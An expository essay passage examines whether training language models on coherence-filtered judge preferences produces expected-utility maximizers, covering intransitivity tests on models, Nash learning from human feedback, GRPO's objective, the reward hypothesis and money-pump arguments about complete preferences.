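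The condition follows from a simple random utility model in which each item has a fixed score, the chooser adds noise to both scores, and the higher total wins. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, a larger gap between scores can't make the better item win less often. The gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. More general random utility models allow the noise to be related across items, which can amount to drawing from many rankings. Violations are therefore evidence only against a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise.

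Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks of 50 items each. The models chose the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each model compared every pair several times, in both orders and with four prompt wordings.

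For every trio of items, the team measured how far the win rate of the top item over the bottom one fell short of the required minimum. They fitted a statistical model in which one item's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their average win rates, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of language model and task, which rejects the hypothesis that the choices come from a single ranking plus independent noise. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

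The violations remained when the team analysed each combination of wording and presentation order separately, so wording and order don't explain them. The size of the violations varied widely. The typical shortfall beyond what noise would produce was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With so many repeated comparisons, the test can detect violations too small to matter in practice.

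Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each comparison, this model picks one of the rankings with a fixed probability and then chooses according to that ranking's Bradley–Terry scores, with some chance of a random guess. They summarized the probabilities $\pi_k$ as an effective number of rankings,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big),$$

which is 2 for two equally likely rankings and about 1.4 when one has a 90 percent share and the other 10 percent. On the moral dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The latter is close to the limit of five, and in tests on artificial data the method recovered five rankings less reliably than four or fewer. In most cases, the model with several rankings predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single-ranking model, with the largest gains on the moral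 dilemmas and half-lives.

Human answers to the same dilemmas had an effective number of 2.57. The ranking with the largest share, 59 percent, favored children and pregnant women, and another with 26 percent favored doctors and executives. These results fit conflicting standards well. The factual tasks fit less well, because city size has one correct standard, yet OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 on city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items.

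Cycles could also come from a third source, systematic errors by the judge, which are neither random noise nor a conflict of values. A filter that assumes errors are independent may then remove correct verdicts, because several related mistakes can outvote a correct one.

Chawla and colleagues say only that the models' choices look as if they came from several rankings. They did not look inside the models for separate value systems, and they note that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from one ranking with related errors across comparisons. A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas, but those choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise would explain. That could happen if some pairs were harder to compare than others. Another test seldom found that mixtures of rankings fitted models' moral choices, so the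 evidence for several rankings may also depend on the items and the method.

None of the study's four tasks involved comparing chatbot responses. The study makes it less plausible to assume by default that language models' cycles are random error around one ranking, but it doesn't show what share of a judge's cycles during training comes from conflicting standards.

### When the conflict is real

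If a cycle comes from conflicting standards, the filter imposes a ranking instead of recovering one. In the example with accuracy, clarity and brevity, dropping C over A leaves the accuracy ranking, A, B, C. Dropping A over B leaves the clarity ranking, and dropping B over C leaves the brevity ranking. The remaining preferences for that group therefore match only one standard's ranking, and an arbitrary tie-break determines which.

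Accuracy may be the winning standard for one group and brevity for the next. This weakens the idea that the filter reveals coherent preferences the judge already has and passes them to the model.

### Training without removing the cycles

Developers can also keep the cycles and change what they train the model to do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. The preference model doesn't score responses individually, so its estimates don't have to fit a ranking.

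Training then becomes a game between two policies, where a policy is a set of probabilities for giving each possible response. Each policy tries to produce responses that beat the other's. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner.

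In the three-way cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, no single response is best. For example, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. The equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. Every response wins exactly half the time against that mixture, so no rival policy can beat it.

Munos and colleagues use a similar example with three types of people, each with a strict preference about a different pair of responses. If the types are equally common, the equilibrium again mixes the three responses equally. If one type becomes slightly rarer or more common, the mixture changes only slightly and preserves some of the disagreement. But when that type is slightly rarer, a reward model scores one response slightly higher, and a policy that maximizes this reward always gives that response. When the type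 is slightly more common, the reward-maximizing policy always gives a different response.

A mixed policy isn't by itself evidence of cycles. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and with that penalty even a model trained on ordinary rewards gives a variety of responses. In a cycle, the best response depends on which responses the model already gives, whereas with a fixed score for each response it stays the same whatever the model does.

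Because of this dependence, training can go around in circles instead of settling at the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, has the model compete against a blend of itself and its original version. They proved that, in a simplified setting with a separate probability for each response, the method converges to the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalty. In a text summarization test judged by Google's PaLM 2 Large, the best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8 percent of the time. The team cautions that the comparison doesn't establish which approach is better, partly because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. Among later work that builds on the same game, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) develops versions that account for risk as well as the average win rate.

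Comparing every pair with a preference model takes many more evaluations than scoring each response once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid most of that cost with a general preference model, which gives each response several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, response i has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and its score against response j is

$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

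The logistic function turns this score into a probability. If every b equals 1, the score is $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If we treat the two numbers as coordinates and space three responses evenly around a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next about 70 percent of the time. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends this approach by separating the transitive part of the preferences from the cyclic part.

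Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on cycles built from responses with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They created the cycles by changing the standard from pair to pair, for example using honesty to compare A with B and helpfulness to compare B with C. The model predicted 100 percent of these preferences correctly, while a single-score reward model predicted 50 to 63 percent. A single score can get at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle right. Because the team selected the cycles and used data from the training set, the test shows that the model can represent conflicts between standards, but not how common they are.

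The benefits for the trained model are less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with each kind of preference model and had GPT-4-turbo compare the trained models' answers with its own. Using their smaller preference models and their own training method, they got a win rate of 48.3 percent after three rounds with the general model and 44.2 percent with the single-score model. But the answers from training with the general model were about 20 percent longer, and adjusting for length reversed the order, to 37.7 percent for the general model and 42.2 percent for the single-score model.

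## What separates an acyclic ranking from an expected-utility function

Even if all of a judge's contradictions were random errors and a filter removed every one, the result would only be a cycle-free ranking of the responses to one prompt. An expected-utility function also includes a verdict on every pair, the strength of each preference, a scale that stays the same across groups of responses, and a way to weigh one prompt against another. The scoring rule and the training algorithm supply numbers for all of these, so the rewards can look like utilities even where the judge expressed no opinion.

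### Ties become rankings

When a judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie, the filter does not change the verdicts because they contain no cycle. A, B and C then score 1, 0 and −1, so the reward ranks A above C despite the tie. Giving each response a single number is enough to make the ranking transitive.

The scores also remove preferential gaps. Suppose a judge, like the traveller, cannot rank a week in Bangkok, with or without a free breakfast, against a week at home. It would report that Bangkok with breakfast beats Bangkok without it, and that each ties with home. The scores are then 1 for Bangkok with breakfast, 0 for home and −1 for Bangkok without breakfast. This ranks home strictly between the two trips, although the judge had no preference between home and either of them. Ranking home first or last would fit the judge's one strict preference equally well.

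So the scoring step makes the ranking complete, as would any method that gives each response one number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a reward function can only encode goals that make every pair of options comparable.

The judge's instructions also make its rankings somewhat more complete. In their main experiments, Liu, Zhang and colleagues told the judge to declare a tie only when responses were "genuinely equivalent" and to pick a winner even when the advantage was small. A judge that found one response more accurate and the other more creative had no way to say it couldn't rank them. In the team's tests, judges declared a tie in only about 8 percent of comparisons, or about one tie for every two groups of four responses.

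### A ranking leaves out strength

When a judge ranks three responses A, B and C with no ties, their scores are 2, 0 and −2. A model that always writes B averages 0, and so does a model that writes A half the time and C the other half. The two models therefore earn the same average reward, but the judge never compared them.

Whether B for certain is better than a coin flip between A and C depends on how close B is to A. If a user asks about the dose of a medicine, A might be correct and clear, B correct but clumsy, and C dangerously wrong. Almost anyone would then choose B for certain. If the user asks for a poem, A might be superb and the other two forgettable, and the coin flip is better. On a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A, B might belong at 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The ranking is the same in both cases, and the scoring rule puts B at 0.5 in both, because wins minus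 losses places neighbouring responses exactly 2 points apart in any ranking without ties.

To find out where B belongs, we would have to ask about gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how to express strength using nothing but preferences. An agent prefers A to B by the same amount as it prefers C to D exactly when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}D \sim \tfrac{1}{2}B + \tfrac{1}{2}C.$$

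A judge that compares one response with another is never asked to choose between gambles. Two of the four axioms of expected utility, independence and continuity, are about such choices, so the judge's verdicts neither satisfy nor violate them.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give a test that shows how much an acyclic ranking leaves out. Let M(a, b) be the margin by which someone prefers a to b. The margins are differences between scalar rewards only if they add up, so that for any three options

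$$M(a, c) = M(a, b) + M(b, c).$$

If we record every win as a margin of 1, the margins are inconsistent even for a perfect ranking of A, B and C. The margin of A over C is 1, but the margins of A over B and B over C add up to 2.

Because of this failure, a perfect ranking of responses can lead to a cycle among models. Suppose nine responses are ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each of three models writes three of them equally often: P writes 2, 4 and 9, Q writes 1, 6 and 8, and R writes 3, 5 and 7. If we draw one response from each of two models and compare them, P beats Q in five of the nine pairings, Q beats R in five, and R beats P in five. Each model is a gamble over responses, and no expected-utility function can rank gambles in a cycle. (If the rank numbers were utilities, all three models would tie at an average of 5.) *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* describes a theory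 that generalizes von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to allow such cycles. A model that could write response 9 every time would beat all three, so the cycle matters only if training can't produce that model.

Reward models based on Bradley–Terry infer the strength of a preference from how often one response beats another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that this measures how obvious an improvement is, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without a glaring spelling mistake to the same response with it, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both improvements win almost 100 percent of the time, so the model treats them as equally large.

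Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to get one response rather than the other, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on which response people preferred. That comparison favours the model trained on amounts, because it trained on the same quantity it had to predict. Payments measure utility only if every extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying, as Whitfill and Slocum assume. Still, a labeller who states an amount gives information that a ranking doesn't contain.

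### The same pair gets different scores in different groups

A ranking of four responses without ties gives scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. If X ranks just above Y, the gap between their scores is 2, but if X is first and Y is last, the gap is 6. The judge's verdict on X and Y may be the same in both cases, and the gap differs only because the other two responses rank differently.

Utilities have no natural unit, so we might try to explain the two gaps as one preference on two scales. That doesn't work, because the relative sizes of gaps change as well. Suppose the judge ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and the group has a fourth response whose quality varies:

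| Response | Fourth response between X and Y | Fourth response between Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 |
| Y | −1 | 1 |
| Z | −3 | −3 |

A coin flip between X and Z has an average score of 0 in both groups, which is higher than Y's score in the first group and lower than Y's score in the second. Neither the coin flip nor Y involves the fourth response, so an agent with a fixed utility function would make the same choice both times. Normalization doesn't remove this inconsistency, because the scores have the same spread in both groups, so the algorithm divides them by the same number.

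### One ranking for each prompt

Even if the judge supplied a full expected-utility function for each of the 1,000 prompts in the filter experiments, each function would have its own arbitrary unit. We would still need 999 conversion factors to weigh a better answer to one prompt against a worse answer to another.

In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A corrects a serious medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always select the best available model, because two sets of preferences can produce identical comparisons even when they have different best models. Group normalization makes the problem worse, since it gives every ranking of four responses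 without ties the same spread, regardless of how much better the best response is than the worst.

The proof assumes the model cannot give its best response to every prompt at once. If it could, there would be nothing to trade off and the rankings would be enough. Real training seems to involve trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization, 27 percent had a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

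A reward for each separate response also can't express some goals that concern several responses together. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. No Markov reward makes those four policies better than all others.

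The same thing happens if a developer wants a model to use either British or American spelling, as long as it doesn't mix them. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards on two prompts, with b for British and a for American. Then

$$[r_1(b) + r_2(b)] + [r_1(a) + r_2(a)] = [r_1(b) + r_2(a)] + [r_1(a) + r_2(b)].$$

The left side is the total score of the two consistent policies, and the right side is the total for the two mixed ones. These totals are equal, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than both mixed ones. A developer can reward British spelling or American spelling, but not consistency itself. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

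The concern about utility maximizers also involves preferences over states of the world, while the judge ranks texts. Ranking a clear explanation of how to save money above a muddled one doesn't imply any preference about whether the user saves money, let alone about whether the model has money.

Utility functions over a system's own actions also barely restrict how it behaves. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that for any fixed rule of behaviour, we can define a reward of +1 for the action the rule prescribes and −1 for anything else. Following the rule then maximizes reward.

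### When a goal can be written as a reward

The reward hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals this is true of. They define a goal as a set of preferences over gambles on histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions.

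If those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u on histories, and we can define the reward for each step as the change in u that it brings. But that change may depend on everything that happened before. For a Markov reward, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the gamble A with an extra step t added at the beginning. The axiom requires that for some number γ(t) between 0 and 1,

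$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In terms of utilities, this says that

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Adding the same first step to two futures can shrink the difference between them or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse it. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$ for every history h. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that an undiscounted sum of rewards needs a stronger condition, additivity.

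The spelling goal breaks the fifth axiom because changing the first step reverses the preference between the two futures. The developer wants the second answer in British spelling if the first was in British spelling, and in American spelling if the first was in American spelling.

Some other reasonable goals violate at least one of the original four axioms. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent maximizes one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit, and its preferences violate both independence and continuity. A developer has this kind of goal if they want a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average rate of harmful answers below some threshold.

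These conditions are much stronger than having no cycles. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that a preference relation does not determine a unique reward function until someone decides how rewards combine. The filter's designers decided this when they chose to count wins minus losses.

### Reinforcement learning maximizes an expected score

A defender of the second step can accept all of this and argue that the judge's preferences don't matter. Training uses numbers, and reinforcement learning raises their expected value. With a fixed reward r, the objective is

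$$J(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

where P(x) is the frequency of prompt x and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers with y. This is the expected-utility formula, with prompts and responses as outcomes. It ranks every pair of policies, assigns a value to every coin flip, and sets an exchange rate between prompts. The numbers may be arbitrary, but the objective satisfies all four axioms whatever the judge thought. If training favours models that do well on an expected-utility objective, then that might be where the pressure toward utility maximization comes from.

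The argument is sound for a fixed reward, but it doesn't depend on the filter. Fixed scores from an ordinary reward model have the same form, and so would random numbers assigned to each response. The clearest case is training on math problems with an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, since this involves no judge and no preferences. If training to maximize expected score produces utility maximizers, developers were already producing them without coherence filtering.

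Many common training methods also depart from the expected-utility formula because they penalize moving away from the original model. Under independence, a coin flip between two equally good options is exactly as good as either one. But if two responses have equal rewards and the original model gives them equally often, always giving one of them incurs a penalty, while choosing between them at random incurs none. The objective therefore ranks the coin flip above either response, which violates independence.

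With group scores, the reward also changes during training. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) raises the expected advantage of the new model's responses over those of the pre-update model. In groups of two, normalization turns every difference into +1 or −1, so only the order counts. A response's value is then the chance that it beats the pre-update model's response minus the chance that it loses.

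Suppose again that A is better than B and B is better than C. Early in training the model might write C most of the time, and later it might write A most of the time:

| Response | Early frequency | Early value | Later frequency | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.9 | 80% | 0.2 |
| B | 10% | 0.7 | 10% | −0.7 |
| C | 80% | −0.2 | 10% | −0.9 |

Early on, B is worth 0.7 and a coin flip between A and C is worth 0.35. Later, B is worth −0.7 and the coin flip is worth −0.35, so the preference has reversed from B to the coin flip. Training first reinforces B and then discourages it. Each update follows an expected-utility formula, but the utility function changes from one update to the next.

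The order of A, B and C stays the same, so a model that can learn to always write A will end up doing so. The changing values matter more when the model has to compromise between prompts, because they affect which compromise training favours.

Dividing scores by their standard deviation causes another departure. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analysed training in which each answer is simply right or wrong. If p is the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, the expected-score objective adds up p over the prompts. They found that GRPO approximately adds up

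$$h(p) = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead. This function also runs from 0 to 1, but it gives extra weight to changes near either end.

This measure isn't an expected utility. Suppose one policy solves the first of two prompts 80 percent of the time and the second every time, and another policy does the reverse. The two are equally good, each totaling about 1.70 on this measure. Flipping a coin to choose between them solves each prompt 90 percent of the time. Independence requires the coin flip to be as good as either policy, but it totals only 1.59. Davis and Recht note that a sufficiently flexible model has the same best policy under both objectives, which is to answer everything correctly. So this departure also matters mainly when the model can't do well on every prompt.

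The difference can be large when outcomes are random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The expected reward is highest when the model reports the true probability, but in a simulation, GRPO drove the predictions to 0.99, the highest available value, whenever the true probability was above one half. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, predicting 0.99 gives an expected reward of about −1.39, compared with −0.61 for predicting 0.7.

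The cause was again the division by the standard deviation. All the predictions in a group face the same outcome. Once most of them are above one half, their rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, and dividing by this larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. With GRPO, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.29, compared with at most 0.04 for the other methods they tested. A judge's random errors can differ from pair to pair within a group, so the same bias need not appear when training on a judge's verdicts.

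GRPO without the division was one of the methods that stayed accurate, so developers can avoid this problem by leaving out that step. If they also used a fixed reward model and dropped the penalty for moving away from the original model, their objective would fit the expected-utility formula exactly, even without a coherence filter.

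## Money-pump arguments and the dispute over completeness

A ranking without cycles is far from enough for an expected-utility function, which requires further axioms. According to the money-pump argument, this hardly matters, because capable agents will come to satisfy those axioms anyway to avoid being exploited.

### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in a 2007 paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. He tried to reach von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from the absence of "vulnerabilities" rather than from axioms. Vulnerabilities are patterns of preference that make a system lose resources and gain nothing in return. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the idea in an essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. It describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to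 the conclusion that an agent whose behavior isn't self-defeating can be viewed as having consistent utilities.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts online as EJT, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
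3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A money pump leads an agent into a dominated strategy, usually for someone else's profit.

### A pump for a cycle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic choosing among three job contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige.

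The academic starts with contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each change. The academic pays to move from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B back to A. The academic is now back to the original contract with $60 less, and the dean can start the cycle again.

This works on someone who considers each offer on its own, and it can also work on someone who compares whole plans but doesn't check whether they will stick to the one they choose. But if the academic knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers, they can reason backward from the last one. Once they held B, they would pay to get A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A after three fees, while refusing it means keeping C after one. They prefer C, so they refuse, and the dean earns $20 for a change the academic wanted.

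Gustafsson's improved version also catches people who reason backward. The dean announces three offers in advance:

1. Pay $20 to keep A, and the meeting ends.
2. Otherwise, exchange A for B, and the meeting ends.
3. Otherwise, exchange A for C or keep A.

At the third offer, the academic would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

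The money pump is a good argument against cycles. But a coherence filter already removes cycles, and only cycles, from a judge's verdicts, so the pump adds little to the filter. To get from an acyclic ranking to expected utility, we would need similar pumps for the other axioms.

Money-pump arguments for transitivity partly succeed. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but treat A and C as a tie, and a coherence filter leaves this pattern in place. Whether anyone can pump this agent depends on what the tie means. If it means indifference, an agent that starts with C pays $1 to move to B and another $1 to move to A. It then accepts $1 to go back to C, since it is indifferent between A and C and likes money, and ends up where it started but $1 poorer. A commenter on Thornley's post described this pump, and Thornley accepted that it rules out this kind of intransitivity.

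If the tie is a preferential gap, the agent may keep A despite the extra dollar. Another commenter suggested a different pump, in which the agent first chooses between A and C. It might pick C, then pay a penny for B and another for A, ending up two cents worse off than if it had picked A at once. Thornley replied that an agent that foresees these offers will pick A. The commenter pointed out that, oddly, the agent would even pay a penny for A to avoid getting C with the later offers attached, though it might have picked C without them. Thornley agreed that paying for fewer options looks irrational, but it isn't a dominated strategy. Thornley also conceded that real AI agents may not know their future offers, and in that case the pump seems to work.

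### A pump for a preferential gap

Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose a traveller cannot rank a week in Bangkok against a week at home. Let A be the Bangkok trip with free breakfast, A− the same trip without it, and B the week at home. The traveller prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each Bangkok trip.

The traveller holds A. A broker offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−. The traveller has no preference against either swap, so they might accept both and end up with A− when they could have kept A. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

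Unlike the academic, the traveller can avoid the loss without going against any preference, by refusing one of the swaps. The pump is therefore "non-forcing". The broker also can't rely on it for a profit, and may end up having only exchanged B for A.

Gustafsson tries to build a pump that does force the loss. The argument relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options still within reach should affect a choice. Once the traveller has swapped A for B, the lost breakfast is no longer within reach, so taking A− is not irrational at that point. But making both swaps is irrational, so Gustafsson concludes that the first swap must be the mistake. This leads to a rule of precaution that an agent should not give up a sure option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything it prefers.

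An agent that follows this rule refuses the broker's first swap. But the broker can use the rule against it. Let A−− be slightly worse than A−, and B− slightly worse than B, with gaps between every version of the trip and every version of the week at home. The agent holds A, and the broker announces four offers:

1. Take A− and stop.
2. Otherwise, take A−− and stop.
3. Otherwise, take B and stop.
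4. Otherwise, take B− or keep A.

At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either B− or A. Going on at the third offer might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so precaution requires it to take B. At the second offer, the agent might choose either A−− or B. Going on at the first offer might therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A−. Precaution therefore requires the agent to take A−, even though refusing every offer would have left it with A.

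The weak point is the rule of precaution, which seems to treat a lack of comparability as indifference, and that is close to assuming completeness. One commenter on Thornley's post compared an apple, a banana and a slightly worse banana. Precaution requires us to choose the banana over an apple with even a tiny risk of the worse banana. This would make sense if we were indifferent between apples and bananas, because the small disadvantage would break the tie, but not if we couldn't compare them.

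Completeness matters because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only what is "almost" a money pump. An agent that won't accept any chance of some terrible outcome might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk of it and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

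### What the theorems establish

Thornley argues that the premise about theorems is false. Writers on AI safety have cited several results in support of it, and none of them connects a failure to maximize expected utility with dominated strategies in the way the argument requires:

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected-utility function | Any link between violating the axioms and dominated strategies |
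| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, or any link to dominated strategies |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution | A reason to expect completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

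Thornley traces the problem to Omohundro's paper, which ignores completeness. As a result, Omohundro mistakes acyclic preferences for transitive ones and treats any transitive relation as a ranking of all the options. Anyone who infers a utility function from a coherence filter makes the same mistake if they assume the absence of cycles is enough.

Money-pump arguments rely on assumptions about how agents choose, so they are not theorems. Thornley proposes that agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down, a policy that defeats every money pump for completeness. Under this policy, a traveller who has given up A for B will refuse to swap B for A−. Refusing doesn't go against the traveller's preferences, since the traveller doesn't prefer A− to B. The policy also defeats the four-offer pump, because an agent that trusts itself to follow the policy doesn't need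 to take precautions.

Thornley argues that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences, assuming that strict preference is transitive and that the agent knows what offers are coming and can reason backward. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. The policy rules out B because it is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. The agent would therefore not have turned down A, because it would have foreseen that both B and C were worse.

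Thornley revised the policy after a commenter raised a case like the following. An agent turns down $50 in favour of a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and someone then offers $40. Since $40 is worse than $50, the original policy would have the agent refuse and leave with nothing. The revised policy applies only when the agent has learned nothing new since it turned the option down.

Gustafsson would object that the policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, because it lets past options affect present choices. Philosophers disagree about whether that is irrational. But the argument about AI is a prediction about how agents will behave, and the policy's rationality doesn't matter for that. If some capable agents do take account of the options they have turned down, they can keep their preferential gaps and avoid money pumps.

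### Replies from the comments

Several commenters objected to the title, saying that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously a coherence theorem in any ordinary sense. Thornley accepted their use of the term but insisted that no theorem supports the premise.

One commenter found completeness reasonable and asked for an example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another suggested that a system might lack complete preferences because comparing every pair of options would take too many resources, because it copies the incomplete preferences of humans, or because it falls back on a default in unfamiliar situations.

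A more serious objection is that Thornley's policy effectively gives an agent complete preferences. On this view, decision theory describes what an agent does, and an agent that has gaps in its preferences but remembers its past choices acts more and more like one without gaps. For example, once it has chosen A over B, it must refuse anything worse than B if it could have A instead. Thornley agreed that such an agent must act as if its preferences were complete after a wide enough variety of decisions, but argued that this could take a very long time or never happen. Until then, the agent can still lack a preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly better version of B.

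Another commenter argued that expected-utility maximizers are a simple and natural kind of agent, so anyone trying to build the most powerful agent possible will probably get something close to one. Thornley thought this might well be right, but wanted to refute a different claim, that a powerful agent which isn't a maximizer at first will later become one to avoid exploitation. The difference matters for training because developers could produce a maximizer for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

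### Closing the gaps by contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with gaps would gain by closing them. They model such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and they exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

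| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about whether anchovy is better or worse than those two. As a pair, they therefore have a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings, just as the traveller has a gap between home and each trip.

Suppose they share a pizza on 200 evenings. On 100 of them they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy, which John vetoes. On the other 100 they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, which David vetoes. They could instead agree to give up one or both vetoes:

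| Plan | Result | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both vetoes | 100 mushroom, 100 anchovy | 400 | 300 |
| Give up both vetoes | 100 anchovy, 100 pepperoni | 500 | 400 |
| Give up John's veto only | 200 anchovy | 600 | 200 |
| Give up David's veto only | 100 mushroom, 100 pepperoni | 300 | 500 |

Both do better if they agree to give up both vetoes than if they keep them. They then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their ranking no longer has a gap.

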